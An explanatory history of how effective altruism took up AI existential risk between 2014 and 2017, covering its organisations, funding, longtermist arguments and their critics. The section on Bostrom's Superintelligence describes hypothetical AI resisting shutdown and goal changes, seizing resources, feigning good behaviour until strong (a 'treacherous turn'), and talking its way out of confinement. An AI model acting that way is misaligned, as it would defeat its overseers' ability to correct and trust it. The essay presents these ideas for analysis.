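# How Effective Altruism Took Up Existential Risk from AI, 2014 to 2017

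## Effective altruism and AI risk before 2014

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and who give money, choose jobs and run organisations with that aim. In its early years, outsiders knew it mainly for its advice to support charities that fight malaria and parasitic worms in poor countries, on the grounds that a dollar does far more good there than in a rich country. Between 2014 and 2017, advanced artificial intelligence also became a priority for the movement's largest funder, its main conferences and several of its organisations.

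Concern about AI had its own founders, donors and websites, and its oldest organisation predated everything in effective altruism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* traces the movement to applied ethics, speculative technology and philanthropy. That is a fair description of what the movement became, but in 2007 the philanthropists and the technologists were separate circles that had only just begun to meet.

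### The charities and the name

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to research charities and recommend a few of them to donors. They looked for programmes that Karnofsky later described, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, as "proven, cost-effective, scalable", meaning that they had good evidence behind them, a low cost for each person helped, and a use for more money. In 2013 nearly all the money GiveWell influenced went to four charities: GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in East Africa; the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets; and two programmes that treat parasitic worms. GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in gifts that followed its recommendations that year, of which $9.25 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

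Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that many friends and colleagues wanted to join him in pledging part of their income to charity. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher. Members pledge at least 10 percent of what they earn. Giving What We Can counts 64 members and $21 million in pledges from its first year, but that sum covers members' whole working lives and doesn't show how much they had already given. Volunteers ran the organisation until the summer of 2012. Its purpose then was to fight poverty in the developing world, according to REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study from the official assessment of British university research.

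Ord had also written a paper that provided much of the case for the pledge. It compared health programmes for people in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that a donor who picks carelessly can easily lose 99 percent of the good the money could have done. Most of what distinguishes effective altruism follows from taking that finding seriously and applying it beyond health.

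The Oxford group soon applied it to careers. 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people on how to do good through their jobs. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates it to October 2011. The two Oxford groups wanted to register as one charity, and they needed a name for both the charity and the people in it. "'Do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks," MacAskill wrote to colleagues that October, in an email reproduced in his *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014). On 5 December 2011, a small group that included Ord, MacAskill and another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, voted for the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA).

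The wider movement took some time to adopt the phrase. The blogger Jeff Kaufman was still leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" when he wrote *A Name for a Movement?* (2012). At the end of February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

### How effective altruists compare causes

A cause area is a broad problem that people can choose to fund or work on, such as global poverty, farm animal welfare or AI risk. EA organisations use three tests to compare cause areas.

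- **Importance** is the size of the problem. Malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, scores higher than a disease that kills a few dozen.
- **Neglectedness** is how little other people are doing about it. One more researcher adds more to a field of three people than to a field of three thousand.
- **Tractability** is how much more work would help. A cheap net prevents malaria, whereas no amount of money will at present stop an earthquake.

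The three tests do not specify who should benefit. A problem that most people find strange can pass all of them, and its strangeness may even help, since strange problems tend to attract few workers. People who joined the movement because of an interest in mosquito nets and accepted the tests had therefore accepted, perhaps without noticing, that another cause might one day take priority. A cause like AI had difficulty meeting GiveWell's earlier standard, which required proof, because nobody can run a trial on a disaster that has not happened.

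### The institute, the philosopher and the blogs

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, seven years before GiveWell existed. The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says its founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. In the three years after the founding, Yudkowsky came to believe that such AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

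The problem of making a powerful AI system pursue what people intend, and not a flawed stand-in for it, is now called the value alignment problem. Yudkowsky called a system that did this "Friendly AI". The standard illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine has no malice, but people and everything they care about contain material that it could turn into paperclips, and its goal gives it no reason to stop. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces the example to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would soon head his own institute.

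For most of its first decade, the Singularity Institute was associated with transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with talks on robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. It sold the conference to Singularity University in December 2012 and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations (MIRI, 2013). The institute also cut back on public outreach and concentrated on mathematical research. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015, much of the credit for this shift and for improving relations with effective altruists.

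Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, for an initial term of three years, with money from James Martin, whose gift also created the university school that housed it. AI was one of its several interests. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. In the early years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. Sandberg, who worked there at the time, recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills.

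Interest in existential risk held the place together. Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction, but also a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Karnofsky, who encountered the idea in 2007, at first took it to mean only extinction.

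A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not it would end humanity. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. The difference matters most to people who give great weight to future generations, because they consider the loss of everyone who would have lived later far worse than the deaths themselves. The Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures, later preferred the broader category. FHI used both terms. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risk, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a book on the subject.

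AI moved to the centre of FHI's work only around 2010 or 2011, and partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew into a research project and then into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

The ideas reached most of their early audience through blogs. Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog connected with FHI, and later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate. The community site LessWrong grew out of a long series of posts by Yudkowsky on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Much of the writing had nothing to do with AI. Karnofsky remembered both sites as mostly about rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and act on them.

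Yudkowsky's writing worked rather well as a way of finding donors, whether or not anyone planned it. For MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the institute. Of the roughly 35 who replied, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

### Where the two circles met

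Karnofsky met members of the AI circle in GiveWell's first year. They included Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, and the researcher Carl Shulman, and they pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. He found them interesting and went to their 2011 summit, but he doubted that he should change his priorities because of them. He called them "pre-effective-altruists" because altruism had not struck him as one of their central concerns in 2007, though it later became one. In 2010 a LessWrong writer argued for giving generously and effectively, and late that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. Karnofsky believed the site had rarely discussed the topic before.

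Some people in Oxford belonged to both circles. When Ord founded Giving What We Can, which asked people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty, he was a research fellow in the Oxford Martin School, which included FHI. He later became a senior research fellow at FHI itself (University of Oxford, *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*, 2022). He was working on catastrophic risk almost from the start of the charity. In 2010 he published a paper with Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand about estimating the risk of very unlikely disasters. If physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet, the chance that they have made a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is surely larger than one in a billion, so the figure is less reassuring than it seems.

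FHI also gave Giving What We Can administrative help and hosted some of its events, and Beckstead, who had voted on CEA's name, went on to work at FHI. Whether existential risk was the founders' aim from the beginning is disputed. The shared offices are not enough to show that it was, but they do show that the people who built the Oxford side of effective altruism already knew about AI risk before 2014. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, while FHI's researchers learned from them to choose topics by asking where their own work would make the most difference.

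LessWrong was close to indispensable to MIRI but a minor source of donors for GiveWell, and a typical GiveWell donor in 2013 may well never have heard of Yudkowsky. Of 2,649 people who told GiveWell how they had found it that year, 78 (3 percent) named LessWrong. That was twice as many as named Giving What We Can, but 23 percent named Peter Singer, the philosopher who had argued for decades that people in rich countries must help the global poor.

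### Four focus areas

In the summer of 2013, Leverage Research, a group that wanted to grow the movement, hosted an Effective Altruism Summit. GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and MIRI took part. A week later, Muehlhauser published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013), which sorted the movement into four parts, in rough order of size and visibility.

| Focus area | Aim | Main organisations he listed |
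|---|---|---|
| Poverty reduction | Better health, income and education for the global poor | GiveWell, Good Ventures, The Life You Can Save, Giving What We Can |
| Meta effective altruism | Helping altruists choose causes, improve their skills and recruit others | 80,000 Hours, Center for Applied Rationality, Leverage Research |
| The far future | Protecting the very large number of people who may live later, chiefly by reducing existential risk | FHI, MIRI |
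| Animal suffering | Reducing the suffering of animals at the lowest cost | Effective Animal Activism |

Muehlhauser ran MIRI, which gained from being presented as equal to GiveWell's side of the movement. But he did not exaggerate the size of MIRI's cause. He put the far future third, and he reported that some effective altruists, including Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, thought ordinary work such as fighting poverty might help the far future much more than direct attempts to protect it. He also wrote that much of the movement's analysis and discussion took place on LessWrong, which helps explain how a cause with so little money could have so large a share of the conversation.

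People kept using the list. Years later, one reader thought it had done more good than harm, but complained that people had begun to speak of "the four cause areas of EA" as if no others could exist. The list's continued use helped AI risk considerably, because newcomers learned from it that the far future was one of those cause areas.

### Money and expert opinion at the start of 2014

MIRI raised about $1.66 million in the year from March 2013, roughly a tenth of what GiveWell had directed to its top charities over almost the same period. This was about 75 percent more than the year before, and more than half of it came from three donors. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $525,000 in the currency XRP, the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, gave $100,000. MIRI had begun to apply for foundation grants but received none.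 The donations paid for three full-time researchers on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI had great difficulty finding donors who had not already spent a long time around effective altruism, rationality or the idea of existential risk.

FHI drew on different sources. The Martin School gave it £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through a programme on future technology, and a private donor added £225,000. Only part of this funding concerned AI catastrophe, since the same programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47 percent of jobs. Good Ventures, whose money would later matter most, made $895,000 in grants in 2013 on the advice of GiveWell Labs, the arm of GiveWell that looked beyond proven charities. The recipients worked on development, drug policy and the evaluation of government programmes, and none worked on AI.

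AI researchers were mostly not worried. In 2008 the president of their main professional association convened a panel of leading figures to consider AI's long-term effects. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records general scepticism about any large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass human ability. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled in a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the field was thought to need careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, seemed too alarmist.

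Karnofsky gave this silence considerable weight when he published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. There were exceptions before 2014. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in September 2013. But speaking at these meetings was far from endorsing MIRI's case, and Karnofsky remembered asking himself in those years why "no (or few)" people with relevant expertise endorsed it.

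## The arguments for treating AI as a charitable cause

The case for AI risk that Karnofsky found so few experts endorsing consisted of three arguments, which people often failed to distinguish. One starts from the enormous number of people who may live in the future. Another, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*, concerns what a machine far more capable than people would do. The most modest considers only people alive now, and compares the cost of protecting them with the cost of saving a child from malaria. Bostrom's argument describes a danger, but a donor also needs one of the other two to show that charitable money is well spent on reducing it.

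### The size of the future

Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that a civilisation that spread through the nearby galaxies could use the stars' energy, which now goes unused, to support far more people than have ever lived. A total utilitarian thinks the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, and so must count every year of delay in settling space as a vast loss of happy lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years and a delay wastes only a small fraction of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, sum up his conclusion as a duty for total utilitarians to maximise the chance that humanity ultimately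 settles space.

Ten years later, Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) estimated the value of small reductions in risk. His cautious estimate leaves out space travel. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth a hundred million lives.

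His larger estimate is 10⁵² lives, and it includes minds that run as software on computers spread across space. Bostrom gave this figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, and then supposed a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

- 10⁵² lives × 1% = 10⁵⁰ expected lives
- 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = a cut in risk of 10⁻²⁰
- 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives

Bostrom's stated total is "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures give 10³⁰. A reader who redid the sum asked other effective altruists about the discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. They confirmed it, and one called it "a minor factor of ten billion". The error understates Bostrom's case, so it doesn't weaken his conclusion, but it is strange that a calculation can be so far off without changing anyone's mind about what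 to do.

Nick Beckstead made the argument with smaller numbers and more care. Besides his ties to CEA and FHI, he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, according to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, his doctoral thesis, reasoned as follows:

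1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future (its value weighted by the probability of getting it) is astronomically great.
3. Some things people could do now would alter the course of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small. Making the future one millionth better is enough.
4. If the future is that valuable and people can alter it by that much, then what matters most for the world is doing what is best for its long-run course.

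The conclusion follows from the steps, and the second step contains most of the moral philosophy. Beckstead defended it with four assumptions. Period Independence means a good century adds the same value to history whatever happened in other centuries. Additionality means a century of people living good lives is better than an empty one. Temporal Impartiality means a century's value doesn't depend on its date. Risk Neutrality means a gamble is worth its expected value, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving one life for certain.

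Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 trillion. That comes to 10 billion expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries. Spectacular success at helping people now might make the present century go twice as well, adding the value of one century. On these assumptions, the small cut in risk is a hundred times better. Beckstead thought humanity as a whole could achieve such a cut, since it had already tracked most large asteroids near the Earth and shrunk its nuclear arsenals.

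Beckstead's thesis is a poor guide to what anyone should fund, as he more or less admitted. It hardly concerns AI, and it also allows for ordinary good works, whose side effects might last a very long time. In one rough calculation, getting through the next century's nuclear dangers a year sooner added 100 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead called his arguments "highly speculative" and didn't claim great confidence in them.

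Karnofsky pointed to the same gap in January 2014, in a recorded conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He accepted for the sake of argument that the future might hold an enormous number of lives. But he thought economic growth since the Industrial Revolution was an unusual run of luck that nobody fully understood, and that any disaster big enough to end it might keep humanity from ever reaching the stars. On that view, donors have much the same reason to care about extreme climate change as about a threat of extinction. Yudkowsky replied that the events that decide humanity's future would probably break with present trends, as self-improving AI would. He needed a separate reason to single out AI, because a large future raises the stakes of everything else too.

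### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He argued that such a machine might have almost any goal, that most goals would lead it to seek resources and resist being switched off, and that people might get only one chance to build it correctly.

The claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) introduced in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

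Bostrom argued that a truly intelligent machine could still devote itself to counting sand, though many people's first reaction is that it would realise the task is pointless. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to understand them.

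Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) points out that Bostrom's defence of the thesis requires only that a machine *could* have stable, overriding final goals, not that engineers will build one. The thesis undermines the hope that a clever enough machine would be good without anyone having to make it so. A stronger reason for worry is Bostrom's separate claim that a simple goal is easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

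Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. He credited the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written in 2008 of the "basic drives" of advanced AI. A machine can do more towards its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine with a new goal would no longer work towards the present one. It also has a reason to acquire energy, matter and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. Bostrom listed several exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals to make its promises believable.

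The book has a variant of the paperclip machine in which an AI is given the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) adds a point that critics often missed, that the machine may know perfectly well what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

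All this would be an engineering nuisance if people could notice the fault and fix it. Bostrom gave two reasons why they might not. One is speed. He described the rate at which a machine's intelligence improves as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve further. Once the machine does most of the work on its own design, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom distinguished a slow transition to superintelligence, over decades or centuries, from a fast one that takes days or even minutes. After a fast transition, the leading project could have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world.

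His other reason was that testing might mislead. While a machine is weak, its makers can shut it down if it misbehaves, so a machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist them. Bostrom called the switch to bad behaviour a "treacherous turn". A long record of good conduct in the laboratory would therefore be little evidence that a machine was safe. He went through ways of confining a machine or shaping its goals and found problems with most of them. A confined machine might talk its keepers into letting it out, and a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin.

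GiveWell's overview gives several reasons to doubt these arguments. Engineers might first build powerful systems that do little except analyse scientific papers, or tools that answer questions without acting on the world. A machine with a badly chosen goal might find a way to set its own score to the maximum and stop there. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating every human, which is much slower than an intelligence explosion would be. The two theses about goals hold up fairly well in the limited form Bostrom gave them. But the speed of the transition and the size of the lead were guesses in 2014, and they determine whether people could correct a fault or would be killed by it. Even a reader who accepted all these claims would not yet know whether a donation could help.

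### A case that counts only the living

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* opens by arguing, without astronomical figures, that "our first priority should be to survive", since a civilisation that survives keeps the chance to solve its other problems. A donor who places no value on future generations can also estimate what survival is worth in money.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $100 million of research on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. The world had about 7.4 billion people in 2016, so the research would save 74,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,350 each. In late 2013 GiveWell put the cost of saving a child's life with mosquito nets at roughly $3,400, a figure it revised repeatedly in later years. On these numbers, AI research would be more than twice as cost-effective as nets, which were among the best options GiveWell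 could find.

Everything depends on the assumed cut in risk, and I can make the answer come out almost anywhere by changing it.

| Assumed cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,400,000 | $13.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 740,000 | $135 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74,000 | $1,350 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,400 | $13,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 740 | $135,000 |

The research and the nets cost the same per life if the research cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 250,000. No trial can show which row is right, but it helps a little to consider separately how large the danger is and how much of it the money would remove. For a cut of 1 in 100,000, the $100 million has to remove a thousandth of the danger if AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the money has to remove a tenth, which would be a lot for any research programme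 to achieve. The field's tiny size strengthened the case for funding it. GiveWell's overview put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, so $100 million would have paid for both for fifty years.

The comparison makes AI look better than it should in some ways. Nets mostly save small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, whereas a disaster in 2060 would kill many people who were already old, and some of the 7.4 billion would have died before then anyway. Research might also do harm, for example by helping someone build dangerous AI sooner. But the argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies or on software minds, and its probabilities are in the range that people ordinarily act on without seeming fanatical. Wearing a seat belt for a ten-mile trip, for example, cuts a driver's risk of death by less than one in a million.

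### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to the astronomical argument is a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet once the promised reward is so large that even a minuscule chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet.

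In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) used the story against AI charities. He wrote that it is easy to make the sums come out right if you invent billions of future people who live for billions of years, perhaps only as software. He added that the argument flattered the people who made it, and that some of them earned their salaries from it. The jibe about salaries doesn't show whether the argument is right, but the complaint about the sums is a fair criticism of Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives. The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint later in 2015.

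Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase "Pascal's mugging", meant it as the name of a fallacy, and in 2013 he objected to the suggestion that his side relied on it. He wrote that people worried about existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities, because there was work to do with at least a middling chance of success. That is a good answer if it's true, but his side then had to show that the chances were that high, and a larger estimate of the future population doesn't help show that.

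Beckstead took the problem more seriously than most people who borrowed his conclusion. He showed that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to fanaticism, his term for the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Rejecting fanaticism meant giving up other principles that seemed obvious to him. He had no solution, and recommended that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully".

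### Karnofsky's discount for shaky estimates

Karnofsky thought he could explain why paying the mugger was a mistake. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not perfect. He wanted donors to judge charities the same way, but many people had told him that charities working against extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

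The method starts with a prior, which is what a donor believes about charities in general before looking at a particular one. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A calculation then gives the charity a value of *x*, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *e*. Dario Amodei, who later became the head of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for GiveWell:

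adjusted value = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, with more weight on the more reliable figure. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1.

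Karnofsky then supposed that a mugger's claims get less reliable in proportion to their size, so that a claim of *X* has an error of *X*. The formula reduces to *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so Pascal has less reason to pay when the mugger promises more.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve. Carl Shulman objected that a normal prior has such thin tails that it treats the eradication of smallpox, which did happen, as practically impossible. Karnofsky had noted that the same analysis could use a logarithmic scale, on which a charity ten times better than average is only unusual. As an invented example, suppose the prior is centred on a typical charity with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and someone values an AI charity at ten billion times the typical one, with an error of three powers of ten. Applied to the exponents,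 the formula reduces the claim of 10¹⁰ to a best guess of 10¹, which still makes the AI charity ten times better than a typical one. A claim of 10²⁰ with the same error would give a best guess of a hundred times better, so making a more extravagant claim would again raise the estimate substantially.

Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment did not rule out all charities working on existential risk. He thought it ruled out those that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument that they could make a difference.

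By 2014 Karnofsky had a broader version of the same idea. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle space. A "sequence thinker", who puts everything into one calculation, halves the vaccine charity's score twice. The same thinker cuts the space charity's score by 95 percent for speculation, then by 75 percent for doubts about its competence, 80 percent because experts prefer vaccines, and 95 percent because such charities have a worse record. Only one part in 8,000 remains, but the space charity still wins if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. An estimate that counts the future settlement of other galaxies can easily be that high.

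A "cluster thinker" judges a choice from several perspectives, such as the calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of any uncertain one. A doubtful argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a doubtful argument that it is ten times better. Karnofsky conceded that this can look odd, since "Charity A seems like the better organization" might get the same weight as "Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important". He defended the approach as protection against the missing step or bad guess that can ruin a long calculation, and he thought successful forecasters worked in much the same way.

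A cluster thinker risks ignoring a strange idea that happens to be right. Karnofsky accepted that sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas, and thought the world had too little of it. He also said that his critics could change his mind by making their argument less uncertain, but not merely by pointing out that it had no visible flaw. For AI, that made the opinions of people who built the systems more persuasive than a much larger estimate of the value of the future.

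### People who may never exist

Bostrom's calculations also assume that it is good to bring happy people into existence. Many people doubt this. Parents who decide against another child don't seem to have wronged anyone, however happy the child would have been. Philosophers call views of this kind person-affecting. The usual argument for them, which Beckstead traced to Jan Narveson, writing in 1967, is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and that people who never exist are no worse off for it. If that is right, the 10⁵² lives don't belong in the calculations.

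Beckstead replied that strict versions of the view are badly wrong about extinction. They imply that if everyone alive happily agreed to have no children, the end of the human race would be bad only because of any loss to the people already alive. A more moderate view gives possible people some weight, but less than existing people. Beckstead thought that a reasonable discount would hardly matter because the future was so large, but by his own figures it could. He had valued the cut in risk at a hundred times as much as doubling the value of the present century. If future lives count for a hundredth as much, the two are equally good. In the 2014 conversation, Yudkowsky didn't claim that creating a life was as good as saving one either, but he put the difference at less than a factor of ten.

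The far future can matter even to someone who sees no value in adding people, because they may care how life goes for those who will exist anyway. Beckstead argued that this matters more the more of them we expect there to be. Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, considers the common intuition that there is no moral reason to create happy people but a strong reason not to create miserable ones, and argues that the long-run future can still matter overwhelmingly. For a donor who accepts these arguments, preventing a lasting tyranny, or an AI that kept people alive in misery, becomes more urgent than making sure that there are people at all.

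### How long the future would last

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has more recently challenged the numbers without disputing the moral theory. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he starts from Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives and argues that such estimates inflate the value of reducing risk. Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *David Thorstad* covers three faults in the estimates: confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignoring the other risks that survivors would face, and relying on doubtful assumptions about population.

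The confusion between extinction risk this century and extinction risk over the whole future is easy to miss. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the average risk of extinction has to stay below about 2 in a million per century. A donor who makes the present century slightly safer does not reduce the risk in the other 9,999,999 centuries.

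The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more. Eliminating this century's risk alone would raise that to five. If the risk is 1 percent per century, eliminating it for this century raises the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain in both cases is one century, which is valuable but not astronomically so. At a steady 1 percent, Beckstead's one-in-a-million reduction adds less than four days of civilisation, compared with the 10,000 years he had counted.

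Bostrom's population figures describe how many people the Earth or the universe could hold, but demographers' projections don't suggest that people will choose to have that many children.

The standard reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall steeply if humanity survives it. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is thin. Beckstead had relied on something like it. He argued that if a long future is possible at all, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk is extremely small, perhaps through better political institutions or by settling other planets. Believers in superintelligence add that a machine with the right goals might prevent every later catastrophe. A donor who accepts the astronomical argument therefore has to be quite pessimistic about this century and extraordinarily optimistic about all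 later ones, though both views could be true.

Thorstad thinks these corrections can lower the value of preventing existential catastrophe below that of malaria prevention. They don't affect the hypothetical $100 million example, because it counts nobody born after the money is spent. He objects to that kind of case because he doesn't believe that existential risk is very high or that the projects donors fund do much to reduce it.

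## Superintelligence, the Puerto Rico conference and the backing of AI researchers

In 2012 Karnofsky found hardly any AI researchers willing to back MIRI. By January 2017 several of the most famous researchers in the field had signed public statements about AI safety, and some had spent days discussing superintelligence with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But the statements they signed were usually much milder than the argument of Bostrom's book.

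### Reactions to Bostrom's book

*Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. In August, Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

In May 2014, before the book appeared, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article for the Independent, a British newspaper, with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

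Musk and Hawking brought AI risk much publicity, but neither worked on AI, and their opinions were no better evidence than those of other clever outsiders. Russell, who also praised *Superintelligence*, was an authority on AI, but he had already given the keynote at an Oxford meeting on the subject in 2013, so the book had not converted him.

Few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015). Conn wrote the article for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded in 2014. It covers a debate at a leading machine learning conference in December 2015, where two of the field's best-known figures explained why they dismissed the worry.

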